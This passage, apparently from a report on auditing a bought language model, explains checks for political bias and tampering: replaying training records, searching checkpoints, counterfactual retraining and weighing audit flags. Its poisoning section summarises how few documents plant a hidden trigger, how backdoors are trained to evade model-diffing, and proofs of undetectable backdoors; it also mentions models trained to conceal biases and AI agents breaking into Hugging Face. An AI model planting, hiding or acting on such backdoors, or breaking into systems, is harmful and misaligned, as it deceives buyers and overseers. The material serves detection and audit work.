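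The 2.5 points are an assumption. Published measurements mostly concern gender bias in older models, but they suggest that the scatter can be large. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) examines copies of the language model BERT that differ only in their seeds. Their average score on one measure of gender bias was 0.45, with a spread of 0.11. The spread would have been 0.05 if the pretraining seed had made no difference. In *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models* (2022), the bias scores of individual professions correlated at only about 0.60 between runs.

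The later stages of training also add variation. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), a study of cognitive biases, describes fine-tuning on the same data with three seeds. For some biases, the score was near zero with one seed and much higher with another. Averages over the seeds were more stable.

Some of this scatter may come from poor tests, as van der Wal and colleagues suspected of their own gender-bias results. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) treats agreement across seeds as one check on whether a bias measure is reliable. The agency can separate test error from real differences between models by testing one model repeatedly. If scores scatter by 1 point across repeated tests of the same model and by 2.5 points across different models, the real differences have a scatter of √(2.5² − 1²) ≈ 2.3 points.

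The reference runs also have to leave out the suspect documents. If the record truthfully lists 40,000 press releases and the agency trains its reference models on all of them, those models will acquire the same tilt and W₁₀₀₀ will look normal.

### Finding the segment

The agency can use checkpoints to look for when the tilt began without doing full reference runs. If the tilt appeared suddenly and lasted, the agency can test the checkpoint in the middle of the run, see which half contains the change, and repeat the test within that half. With 1,000 segments, this takes about ten tests, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

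Suppose the tilt entered in segment 300. W₅₀₀ shows it and W₂₅₀ doesn't, so the agency searches between them, testing W₃₇₅, W₃₁₂, W₂₈₁, W₂₉₆, W₃₀₄, W₃₀₀, W₂₉₈ and W₂₉₉ in turn. W₃₀₀ shows the tilt and W₂₉₉ doesn't, so the tilt must have appeared in segment 300.

One wrong result sends the search into the wrong half, so the measurement has to be accurate. Suppose the full tilt is 6 points, each measurement has a standard error of 1.1 points, and the agency counts a checkpoint as tilted if its measured tilt is at least 3 points. The chance of at least one wrong result in ten tests is then about 3%. If the full tilt is 3 points and the threshold is 1.5, the chance is about 60% with the same standard error.

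Real tilts may also fluctuate during training. *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models* found that bias fluctuated within a single run and differed between runs. If the tilt happened to be low at W₂₅₀, the search would end at an ordinary fluctuation. A sudden and lasting change can also occur without manipulation. In the runs of van der Wal and colleagues, a strong preference for male words appeared between steps 100 and 1,000, around the time the models learned grammatical gender.

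It is safer to test every twentieth checkpoint first, plot the results, and use halving only within a stretch where the tilt clearly rises. The agency could even test all 1,001 checkpoints. If both versions of each question and their answers total 300 tokens, that would take about 300 million tokens. A run like Pythia's trains on about 300 billion, and answering takes less computation per token than training. Halving saves effort mainly when people score the answers.

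Checkpoints from pretraining continue text and don't reliably answer questions, so the agency can instead compare the probabilities they assign to two endings of a sentence, such as "The party with the better housing plan is party A" or "party B". It should use this format for every checkpoint in the search, including those from post-training. *Navigating the digital spectrum* lists multiple-choice scoring, ordinary chat and chat with reasoning as three procedures that may give different political scores for the same model.

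The boundary between training stages needs particular care because the data change there. Ceron and colleagues found that the opinions of Olmo 3's base model were already linked to its training data, and that the link persisted through post-training. But left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 1.77 to one in the main pretraining data and by 6.28 to one in the example answers for post-training, although political documents of any kind were rarer there. A jump in bias at the start of post-training could therefore come from a dataset that nobody deliberately skewed.

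### Removing the suspected cause

Once the search has pointed to segment 300, the agency has to decide which of its roughly 146,000 documents to suspect. It could start with those that mention the party, and classify whether each one supports or opposes it. Ceron and colleagues summarize such classifications as

stance = (S − O) / (S + O)

where S is the number of supporting documents and O the number of opposing ones. With 300 supporting and 100 opposing documents, the stance is 0.5. A segment with a much higher value than its neighbours deserves attention. The labels are somewhat subjective, though. Two people who labelled 200 documents for that study reached an average Cohen's kappa of 0.65, from 0.89 on environmental protection down to 0.48 on financial policy.

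Suppose the agency finds a batch of party press releases in segment 300. To test whether they caused the tilt, it loads W₂₉₉ with its optimizer state and trains three versions of the segment:

- the recorded batches without any change;
- the same batches with each press release replaced by an unrelated document;
- the same batches with an equal number of randomly chosen other documents replaced.

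Replacing the documents is better than deleting them, because a deletion would move every later document forward and change all the following batches, which could itself affect the result. The version with random replacements shows how much any swap changes the result.

Suppose the tilt rises by 5 points in the unchanged version, by 4.8 on average with random replacements, and by 0.9 without the press releases. The press releases then account for about 4 of the 5 points. To rule out chance, the agency can repeat both kinds of replacement five times with different substitute documents. If the results of each kind have a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference of 3.9 points is about six times its standard error of √(1/5 + 1/5) ≈ 0.63. The eleven replays would take about 1.1% of the computation of the original training.

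This establishes the effect on W₃₀₀, but the agency bought W₁₀₀₀. The effect of the press releases might fade over the next 700 segments, or later documents might reinforce it. Repeating the rest of the training without the press releases would take another 70% of the original computation. A compromise that takes less computation is to continue both versions for 20 segments and see whether the gap between them shrinks.

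If later segments contain more press releases, the model may acquire the tilt anyway, and removing one batch will seem to make no difference to the final model. The supplier may also have caused the tilt by filtering out texts that favour the other party, in which case the agency has to add documents instead of removing them. In reinforcement learning, the tilt may come from the program that scores the model's answers. The agency would then have to replace that program and let the model generate new answers, because the recorded ones came from training with the old scores.

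If the segment contained undeclared leaflets, the agency cannot remove them. But the unchanged version would then fail to reproduce the tilt, which would be evidence against the record.

Even a clear result doesn't show whether anyone meant to bias the model. Rager and colleagues note that a refusal can come from deliberate training or from unintended generalization, and that telling them apart requires the training data. In the agency's case, even the training data may not reveal intent, since the supplier's web crawler could have collected the press releases only because they were public.

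### The missing neutral baseline

The supplier might object, with some justification, that no neutral model exists, so the agency can't call any other model biased. Anthropic concedes that there is no agreed definition of political bias or agreed way to measure it. OpenAI wrote reference answers to illustrate its standard of objectivity, and its grader didn't give even those a perfect score. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) rejects the idea that DeepSeek-R1's censorship is a thin layer over a neutral model, so removing it wouldn't uncover an unbiased one.

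Some researchers avoid the need for a neutral point by comparing models with people. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen and Elderson Nosti (2026) have models vote on proposals that real parliaments have already decided, so that models and parties can be placed on the same map. The political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors measured how slanted the answers seem to users, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. Users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. The agency could use the first method to find out which party its model votes with, and the second to learn whether citizens in general share the complaint.

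The agency can detect a change without a neutral baseline, just as a kitchen scale that always reads 50 grams too high will still show that a bag has become 200 grams heavier. McNemar's test uses only the number of answers that moved each way, so 90 moves towards party A and 30 away would give a z of 5.5 even if W₁₀₀₀ already leaned towards party B. Somebody has to decide which answers favour party A, but matched questions make this easier because the two versions differ only in the party's name.

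This reply applies better to the contractor than to the supplier. If the deployed model differs from W₁₀₀₀ and the contractor can't explain why, the agency can complain that it isn't getting the model it bought, whichever way the answers moved. If the tilt was already in W₁₀₀₀, the agency needs a standard to hold the supplier to. The contract could set one, for example by requiring that scores on matched questions about any two parties on the ballot differ by at most 3 points on average. People could still disagree about whether 3 points is fair, but the supplier would have accepted that limit before training began.

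## Poisoned data and hidden triggers in a truthful record

Neither a 3-point limit on matched questions nor a perfect training record would protect the agency from a backdoor that the questions don't trigger. Replay retrains the model on the recorded data, so it would also reproduce any backdoor the data planted.

Suppose the record of the one-weight model lists two examples, a 4 and a 10, and somebody planted the 10 to push the weight up. The weight goes from 0 to 2 and then to 6. A verifier who replays both steps also gets 6, so the reproduction error is 0. The hashes match as well, because the trainer did use the 10.

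If a supplier trains a model on documents that it leaves out of the record, replaying the training can expose the omission. If an outsider plants documents on public web pages and the supplier collects them unknowingly, the record is accurate and passes every check. The record also passes if the supplier writes the documents itself and declares them as ordinary web text. In both of these cases, the documents are in the record for somebody to read.

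### How few documents are enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many poisoned documents an attacker needs to plant a hidden trigger. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights and three seeds for each combination of settings, mostly on about 20 tokens per weight. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each poisoned document started with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The poison was meant to make the model write gibberish when the trigger appears and behave normally otherwise.

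The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents and worked with 250 at every model size. The team measured success by how much perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, rose after the trigger. A rise of 50 already meant noticeably worse text, and the rises at the end of training exceeded 200. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the effect. For the model with 13 billion weights, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

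The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share in two other experiments. In one, the team resumed training a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to that attack.

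These are simple behaviours. Souly and colleagues did not test political bias or whether the pretraining backdoors survive realistic post-training. They do cite a 2023 attack on T5, an older language model, in which 100 poisoned fine-tuning examples were enough to give chosen words and phrases a negative slant. An attacker who wanted the agency's model to disparage party B would be trying something similar.

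An outsider could probably plant enough text to poison a model. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, or about 0.27% of one widely used training dataset. That is more than a thousand times the share that was enough to poison the largest model.

The agency's model trained on about 146 million documents, or 146,000 per segment. The checks described earlier detected much larger changes than 250 documents:

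| Change | Size in the experiments | Equivalent in the agency's record |
|---|---|---|
| Added documents, in the plot of distances from Choi and colleagues | About 3% of a segment | 4,400 documents in one segment |
| Skipped documents, in their memorization test | 5% of a segment | 7,300 documents in one segment |
| Poisoned documents, in the last-layer check by Seddik and colleagues | About 10% of a batch | 100 documents in one step |
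| Enough poison for a gibberish backdoor | 250 documents in the whole run | One document in every four segments |

Exact replay can detect much smaller additions. If the supplier hid 250 documents at random points in training, about 221 of the 1,000 segments would contain at least one, and exactly replaying 12 segments chosen at random would have a 95% chance of including at least one of those 221. If the supplier put all 250 documents into a single segment, the chance would fall to about 1%. If it declared the documents in the training record, replaying the whole run would show no discrepancy.

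### Using the record once there is a suspicion

Suppose a citizen sends the agency screenshots in which an odd phrase makes the chat page praise party A. The agency can search all the recorded documents for the phrase and read the matches. With only the finished weights, it could confirm that the phrase works but not look up where the model learned it.

The wording has to be exact. In the language-switching experiments, phrases that merely resembled the trigger rarely set off the backdoor. If the citizen misremembers a word, the agency may see nothing unusual and drop the complaint.

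If the search finds 250 documents, the agency will want to know where they came from, so the record must include the web address and collection date of every page. If most of the documents came from three websites, the agency can read everything else the supplier took from those sites, including pages without the phrase. It can also compare the documents with copies in a public web archive. A document that never appeared at its stated address suggests that the supplier invented it. A match is weaker evidence, because the supplier could have put the page online itself before collecting it.

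Other buyers may have the same problem. If their suppliers had used Liu and Sharma's system, the agency could circulate the 250 documents, and those buyers could check for them in their own models' records.

The agency can also find the first checkpoint that responds to the trigger, using the same kind of search as for a political tilt, but that checkpoint may come long after the first poisoned document. If 250 poisoned documents were spread evenly over the run, the first would fall in about segment 4 and the hundredth in about segment 400. Since 100 documents were too few in the experiments, the trigger would probably start working only after segment 400. To remove every trace of the poison, the supplier would have to return to segment 3 and repeat almost the whole run without those documents.

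Continuing to train on clean text would take less computation, but the result is hard to predict. Souly and colleagues gave their language-switching models at least 1,700 more steps of clean training. The backdoors had all worked almost perfectly at first, but the clean training weakened them by different amounts depending on how the team had mixed the poison into the data. The supplier would therefore have to keep testing the trigger. Poison in a short fine-tuning stage is easier to remove, because the supplier can go back to the model from before that stage and repeat the stage without the poison.

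### Comparing activations before and after training

Usually nobody knows the trigger, and comparing models' answers to ordinary prompts may not reveal it. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes a model with a hidden assumption that its user is a woman. Neither of the two methods tested found it, because the model never expressed the assumption in the test conversations.

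A verifier who has the weights can look inside the model instead. As a model reads, each layer computes a list of numbers for every token, called activations. The verifier runs the same text through the checkpoints from before and after a training stage and subtracts one set of activations from the other. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, averaged these differences over 10,000 random web texts:

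δⱼ = average over all texts x of ( h_after(x, j) − h_before(x, j) )

Here h stands for the middle-layer activations at token position j, and the team used only the first five positions. Suppose the activations consist of two numbers, and on three texts they shift by (0.9, 0.1), (1.1, −0.1) and (1, 0). The average shift is (1, 0). Averaging cancels out the differences between the texts and leaves the shift that training added to all of them.

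The team interpreted the average shift in two ways. They identified the tokens it makes more likely, and they added an enlarged copy of it to the model's activations as it wrote, which made the text resemble the training material. Training only on sequences of numbers had made one of the models favor cats. The tokens its shift made more likely included "cat", "kitty" and "tiger", although the web texts were unrelated to cats.

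Minder and colleagues studied 33 models with 1 to 32 billion weights, each trained on narrow material such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. An AI agent received the translated tokens and sample texts, and could ask each model and its predecessor five questions. It identified the broad subject of the training for 91% of the models. The best agent without the tokens and texts did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. The agent needed neither the training data nor a trigger, but these models did not have the kind of triggered backdoors that concern the agency.

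The method works much less well on realistic mixtures. The shift seems to be a form of overfitting that arises because all the training examples share a subject. Adding one part ordinary web text to ten parts narrow material weakened the shift considerably. With equal amounts of each, the agent's average grade never exceeded 2 out of 5, which it could earn by naming only the broad subject. The broad training that turns a base model into a chat assistant left little or no trace.

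A contractor who fine-tuned the model only on party press releases would therefore probably leave a trace the agency could read, but a supplier who scattered 250 leaflets through the pretraining data probably would not.

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares the two models' next-token scores instead of their activations. At each position in a sample of texts, it lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most, then counts how often each token appears in the lists. This found more relevant tokens than the activation method in every mixture tested, even with twice as much web text as narrow material.

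They also tried it on a Llama model with 70 billion weights that other researchers had given 52 hidden biases and then trained to conceal them. The list contained tokens related to at least a third of the biases. "Chocolate", for example, reflected a bias toward adding chocolate to recipes whether or not it belongs there. Another bias concerned colour words in Spanish answers, and colour words appeared in the list when the team used Spanish or multilingual texts. The agency should therefore run the comparison on citizens' questions as well as web text.

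### Tests on actual backdoors

In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) tested such methods on five backdoors in a model with 4 billion weights. They added a third comparison, which subtracts the old weights from the new ones, finds the directions in which the weights changed most, and translates these directions into tokens.

In one experiment, the model brought up whales whenever the prompt contained a certain string. A good method should therefore put a whale-related word near the top of its list of 72,558 tokens. The team also tried three versions of the backdoor that were meant to escape detection:

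| What the method compares | Ordinary backdoor | Trained to avoid whale words without the trigger | Units inside layers shuffled and rescaled | Only some matrices trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (best version) | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| Activations (original translation) | 131 | 13,983 | 131 | 4 |
| Scores for the next token | 1 | 8,582 | 1 | 1 |

Each number is the rank of the highest-ranked whale word. A newer way of translating the activations improved the rank of 131 to 2, but it also missed the whales when the model had learned to avoid whale words. No single method worked against every evasion, so the agency should compare the weights and either the activations or the scores.

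A training record would make these evasions harder for the supplier. Shuffling the units isn't a training step, so the segment in which it happened would fail a replay. Training the model to avoid certain words required an extra term in the loss, which the supplier would have to declare in its code or hide from the replay. The recorded settings would show which matrices the supplier trained. An outsider who can only plant documents can't shuffle the units, change the loss or choose which matrices to train.

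The experiment closest to the agency's complaint made the model take a negative view of Elon Musk whenever a prompt was about him. Comparing the weights ranked one of twelve critical words 20th. The best rank for any of these words was 116th when comparing the scores and 2,209th with the original activation method. Even these ranks overstate how useful the methods would be to the agency, because the team knew which words to look for and the agency would not.

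Petrowitsch and colleagues also looked for the triggers. They ranked tokens by how closely each one matched what fine-tuning had trained the model's layers to respond to, and for three of the five backdoors a trigger word came first or second. But trigger words also ranked high in control models trained on the same prompts with harmless answers. A high rank shows only that the model learned to detect a word, so the agency would still have to add the word to ordinary questions and see whether the answers change.

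Such controls are a stricter test than comparing two identical models. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which presents another way of comparing activations, reports no false signals in the easier test. But a model without a backdoor has usually had some extra training, and harmless training on party politics could produce the same party names as a backdoor.

These experiments differ most from the agency's case in the amount of poison. In every backdoored model, between 20% and 50% of the fine-tuning examples were used to create the backdoor. If 250 documents are enough to poison a model like the agency's, the share is less than 0.0002%. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test shares below 20%, and they warn that the effects of a large, legitimate fine-tuning could hide those of the backdoor.

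### What no inspection of the weights can find

Such methods provably cannot detect some backdoors. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes a 2022 proof by Goldwasser and colleagues that a trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect by querying the model. The proof assumes only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that some backdoors stay hidden from efficient tests that read all the weights, but only for networks with a single hidden layer.

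Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger result for deeper networks. Their backdoor lets the trainer change any input substantially while hardly changing the output. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can find two such different inputs with nearly the same output in a reasonable time. The result holds when the first layer consists of fixed random numbers and compresses its input, the later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs are whole numbers within a limited range.

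The backdoored model is also almost impossible to tell from an honest one, even with all the weights and unlimited computing power. Suppose a verifier receives a model that is equally likely to be honest or backdoored. The chance of guessing correctly is at most

½ + ε/2

where ε measures how far the two kinds of model differ statistically. If the first layer turns n inputs into m numbers, ε shrinks roughly in line with √(m/n), so stronger compression hides the backdoor better. With an ε of 0.1, the verifier would be right at most 55% of the time.

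The theorem doesn't apply directly to the agency's model, because training normally adjusts a language model's first layer. Bogdanov and colleagues mention a 2024 result that covers some language models, but it depends on cryptographic tools that are far too inefficient for practical use. The theory shows that a clean result from inspecting the weights can't rule out every backdoor, but it doesn't show that anybody could hide a party bias in this way today.

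A training record gives a verifier more evidence than the finished weights alone, but replaying it would not by itself reveal the backdoor in the theorem. The dishonest trainer uses the same data and updates as an honest one and only generates the random numbers for the first layer differently, so every segment would replay correctly. A statistical test of the starting weights would not help much either, because they look almost exactly as random as an honest trainer's.

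A verified training history can probably avoid this particular limit if the starting weights are regenerated as part of the check. If the trainer has to derive the seed from the hashes of the data, as Choi and colleagues propose, it can no longer choose the random numbers. It would have to search for the special inputs like anyone else, which is infeasible under the theorem's assumptions. However, this argument combines results from two papers and still needs a proof.

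Regenerating the starting weights doesn't help if the model learned its backdoor from declared documents. The verifier then has to find the poison in the data, which may be just as difficult. Souly and colleagues cite a 2025 attack that teaches a model to give particular responses to particular prompts, though neither the prompts nor the responses appear anywhere in the training text. Even if the agency knew the trigger for such a backdoor, it could search all 146 million documents and find no match.

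## Reaching a verdict from several checks

No single check can settle the agency's complaint. The agency should start with the checks that take minutes, and run those that take weeks only if the earlier results make them necessary.

### From complaint to verdict

Before anyone tells the contractor about the complaint, an inspector copies the deployed files, the instructions and the server logs. Otherwise the contractor could restore the original set-up overnight. Before it sees any answers, the agency also writes down its questions, its scoring rules and how large a tilt would have to be to count.

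Suppose the weights on the server match W₁₀₀₀ and the instructions match the version the agency approved. The inspector then asks the matched questions of the complete chat system, the server's model without its instructions, and the agency's stored copy. If only the complete system favoured party A, the cause would be the instructions or software. If the server's model answered differently from the stored copy, the server would probably be loading files other than the ones on its disk.

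In this example, all three favour party A by about 5 points, more than the 3 the contract allows. The contractor is probably not responsible, so the agency turns to the supplier's record. It tests every twentieth checkpoint and finds that the tilt arose between W₂₈₀ and W₃₀₀. It screens all 1,000 segments and finds nothing unusual. It then replays the 20 segments between those two checkpoints and 30 drawn at random from the other 980, and all 50 pass.

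A few undeclared leaflets could still go undetected within the replay tolerance, but declared documents are now the more likely cause of the tilt. The agency reads the political documents in the stretch and finds a batch of party press releases in segment 300. When it retrains the segment with other documents instead, most of the tilt disappears.

The agency can conclude that the model breaches the contract and that these press releases caused most of the tilt in that segment. It can't conclude that anyone put them there to bias the model. Other findings would have led to other checks:

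| Finding | Innocent explanation | Hostile explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deployed file has a different hash | The contractor compressed the model | Somebody edited or swapped the weights | Repeat the declared conversion and compare every weight |
| The tilt disappears without the instructions | An instruction or a stored document has an unintended effect | Somebody added a sentence to favour the party | Restore the added parts one at a time |
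| The stored copy has the same tilt | Ordinary web text leans that way | The supplier tilted the model before delivery | Test earlier checkpoints |
| The weights moved unusually far in one segment | Training became unstable | The supplier added data or joined two runs | Replay the segment |
| A segment fails its replay | The processors round differently, or a dataset changed after training | The supplier left out data or invented a checkpoint | Check the data hashes and replay on the supplier's type of processor |
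| Every replay passes, but the tilt starts in one segment | A new training stage brought a different mix of topics | Somebody planted or selected documents | Replace the suspect documents and retrain |
| A checkpoint is missing | The supplier deleted it to save storage | The supplier is hiding a change | Replay from the last surviving checkpoint to the next one |

### How much a flag means

If few models are manipulated, most of the models that a check flags may be honest. Let p be the share of manipulated models, c the share of those that the check catches, and f the share of honest models that it flags by mistake. The probability that a flagged model is manipulated is

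P = p·c / (p·c + (1 − p)·f)

Suppose p is 1%, c is 95% and f is 4.4%. The last two figures are realistic for small networks: *SciCheck* missed between 3.7% and 5.7% of the dishonest runs, depending on the type of network, and wrongly rejected 4.4% of the honest runs on the cats and dogs. The 1% is an assumption, because nobody knows how common manipulation is. Among 10,000 models, the results would be:

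| | Manipulated | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 100 | 9,900 |
| Flagged by the screen | 95 | 436 |
| Also flagged by a second, independent check | 85.5 | 0.4 |

If the screen flags a model, the probability that the model was manipulated is therefore 95 / (95 + 436), or about 18%. The second check in the table catches 90% of manipulated models and flags 0.1% of honest ones. If this check also flags the model, the probability rises to about 99.5%.

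If the agency requires both flags, 14.5 of the 100 manipulated models go undetected instead of 5. If it accused every supplier whose model failed either check, it would miss only one manipulated model in 200 but accuse about 445 honest suppliers. It makes more sense to use the screen to decide which models get the second check, and to accuse a supplier only if its model fails both.

Citizens have complained about this model, so the agency can't treat it as one picked at random. If one in ten models with such complaints is manipulated, a flag from the screen means a 71% probability that this one is. But the agency has already used the complaints as evidence in reaching that figure, so it can't count the same citizens' screenshots again later.

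The catch rate also depends on the kind of manipulation. If a trainer tampers with a single segment, *SciCheck* puts the chance of drawing that segment at 1.5% to 12%. Suppose a screen catches 5% of such cases and still flags 4.4% of honest models. A flag then raises the probability of manipulation from 1% to 1.1%, and a pass lowers it to 0.99%. The screen is nearly useless for this kind of tampering, though it works well for others. The agency should therefore repeat the calculation for each kind it worries about.

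### Checks that fail together

The 99.5% figure holds only if the second check makes its mistakes independently of the first. In *SciCheck*, the statistical thresholds and the replay tolerance both come from a single reference run that the verifier performs. If that run is unusual, both checks can reject the same honest model.

In the experiments, three of 45 honest cat and dog classifiers, each with about 300,000 weights, failed the replay. *SciCheck* then repeated the trainers' runs with the same seeds but gave the verifier new reference runs. None of the honest classifiers failed this time, so the false alarms had apparently come from the verifier's original reference runs.

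Suppose the agency's second check shares a reference run with the first, and therefore flags 30% of the honest models that the first one flagged. It still catches 90% of the manipulated ones. The probability after two flags is then only about 40%:

| Second check | Honest models flagged twice | Probability of manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, flags 0.1% of honest models | 0.4 | 99.5% |
| Independent, flags 2.2% of honest models | 10 | 90% |
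| Shares a reference run, flags 30% of the honest models already flagged | 131 | 40% |

The middle row matters because very low false-alarm rates are hard to establish. *SciCheck* rejected none of 135 honest runs on the physics data, but a check that wrongly rejects 2.2% of honest runs would also do this about once in 20 tries. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is at most 0.1% would take about 3,000 honest runs without a false alarm, which is impractical for large language models. An exact replay is a better candidate for the second check, because an honest segment should match bit for bit.

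Checks that rely on the same training record can also miss the same manipulation. The memorization test, a search for suspicious phrases and an inspection of the documents are all likely to miss leaflets that the supplier didn't declare. Two independent checks that each miss 10% of manipulated models would together miss 1%. If a shared cause makes both checks miss the same models, together they still miss 10%. Comparing the model's answers is a useful addition because it doesn't rely on the record.

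A second team can help if it works differently from the first. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes assessments in which outsiders choose their own methods instead of repeating the developer's. The agency could have another laboratory write its own replay software and do its own reference runs. This would also partly protect against a dishonest verifier, a problem that *SciCheck* leaves to future work.

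### Wording the result

"The model passed" tells a reader very little. The agency's report should identify the files by their hashes, name the baseline, and give the chance of missing particular kinds of manipulation. It should also list what the auditors couldn't examine. For the invented case, the main findings could read:

> The deployed model and the supplier's original model both favoured party A by 5 points on 1,000 matched questions. The contract allows 3 points. The auditors replayed 50 of the 1,000 training segments, including the 20 in which the tilt arose and 30 drawn at random from the rest. All 50 matched the record within a tolerance of 0.02. If replaying a false segment always exposes it, the random draws had at least a 95% chance of catching a supplier that had falsified 92 or more of the other 980 segments. If only three of those were false, the draws had a 91% chance of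 missing all three. Press releases from party A in segment 300 accounted for about 4 of the 5 points. The auditors found no evidence of why the supplier included them. They did not search for hidden triggers, and the supplier had not kept the answers it discarded during reinforcement learning.

Some published evaluations disclose such limits. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, began its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by stating that it had signed a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. It then listed the access it had received. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines a risk report by Anthropic, METR tries to mark every conclusion that rests on evidence the public can't see. It also assesses whether Anthropic provided enough information to support its main claims.

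The agency should also say how it dealt with effects that could distort the result. OpenAI recommends that evaluators explain how they checked for refusals that hide the behaviour being tested, and for test questions that were in the training data. In the agency's case, a model that refuses to discuss party B could seem neutral if the scorers left out refusals.

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make results informative beyond the specific settings tested. The agency should therefore describe in its report the questions, languages and kinds of asker it used.

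The report should also state how much time the investigators had and who did the analysis. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), three outside researchers had six days on site to investigate. They acknowledged that they had delegated much of the analysis to AI agents with worse judgment than human researchers. Because they disclosed this, readers can take it into account when judging the findings.

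### Access to confidential records

The agency's supplier handed over the weights and the record, but another supplier might refuse because it regards both as trade secrets. For such cases, Shavit proposes a "trusted cluster", a group of processors that both sides trust, with no connection to the outside world. The supplier first gives the verifier only hashes of its record. Later it loads the real record into the cluster, where a program checks it against the hashes, replays segments of the training and reports whether they passed. Other programs can then test whether the training followed the agreed rules, and the verifier never sees the raw data.

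Scher and Thiergart also discuss rerunning part of the declared work in a data centre that all parties trust, but they call this "a tall order". They expect most of the methods in their report to need years of research and development. However, they are mainly concerned with rival governments. A city agency and its supplier could probably agree on a less secure laboratory.

For the agency's last step, someone would have to read the documents that mention a party and judge whether they explain the tilt. A program that reports only a pass or a fail could count those documents, but it could not make that judgment. The supplier might let an outside expert read them under a confidentiality agreement.

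The agency has secrets too, such as its withheld questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators' tests need protection as well as developers' models, and explores cryptography and special hardware as ways to protect both. Scher and Thiergart suggest running evaluations in a processor's protected mode, which could also help show that the tested model is the deployed one. They also recommend interviews and protection for whistleblowers, which may be the agency's best chance of finding out why the press releases were in the data.

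Developers have recently begun to let outsiders see parts of their training records. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly. The employees can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the model architecture. Without the architecture, METR presumably couldn't replay any training on its own.

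OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering them checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on what each assessment needs. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the terms in more detail. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months inside OpenAI, with access to selected checkpoints, relevant training data and records of interventions in training. METR will sample checkpoints and model outputs from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

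This is closer to auditing a training record than testing the finished model is. Apollo Research had argued for such assessments because tests of the final checkpoint may not reveal a model that hides its aims. But the four claims Apollo will examine are about covert behaviour by the models, not about whether the training record is complete, so if OpenAI had left a dataset out of the record, Apollo might never learn of it.

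OpenAI also keeps considerable control. Mother Jones reports that it can withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, and that it chooses which staff Apollo may speak to. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may report OpenAI's refusal to confirm something.

The agency should ask for the same right to report refusals, and it must insist on choosing the segments to replay. If the supplier could withhold segments after the draw, a supplier with three false segments could declare those three confidential, and the 30 random replays would no longer support the percentages in the agency's report.

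### Who bears the cost

One objection to these checks is that they would burden honest developers, who would store checkpoints, accept slower training and submit to audits, while a dishonest developer could keep no record. Honest suppliers would also face most of the follow-up investigations. In the example of 10,000 models, 436 of the 531 suppliers sent for a second check have done nothing wrong.

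Using the less expensive checks first keeps the average cost down. Suppose the screen takes 1.3% as much computation as the original training, and replaying 50 segments takes another 5%. If only 4.4% of honest suppliers need the replays, the average for an honest supplier is

1.3% + 0.044 × 5% ≈ 1.5%

Shavit argues that developers would accept a 1% overhead much more readily than a 20% one, and that very strict demands might reduce compliance. He therefore wants tests with low overhead that trigger those with higher overhead when needed. But the 1.5% figure leaves out storage and any slowdown during training, such as from producing evidence at every update.

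Verification also benefits honest developers. Shavit points out that a responsible company may want to limit what it builds but fear that less scrupulous rivals will undercut it. Verification would let the company prove that it keeps to its limits, and could help to enforce them across the industry. In the agency's case, an honest supplier could use its record to defend itself if the contractor had altered the model. These benefits depend on buyers or governments rewarding suppliers that can be checked.

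Shavit would also treat a refusal to cooperate as an indication of guilt, as in a financial audit. This would make it harder for a dishonest supplier to escape by keeping no record. But it is fair only if the supplier knew before training which records it had to keep. A small company that never saved its optimizer states because nobody had asked for them hasn't done anything suspicious.

Who pays the auditor affects the auditor's independence as well as the developer's costs. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic directly funds the evaluation work of the consulting firm Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that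 would use their own money.

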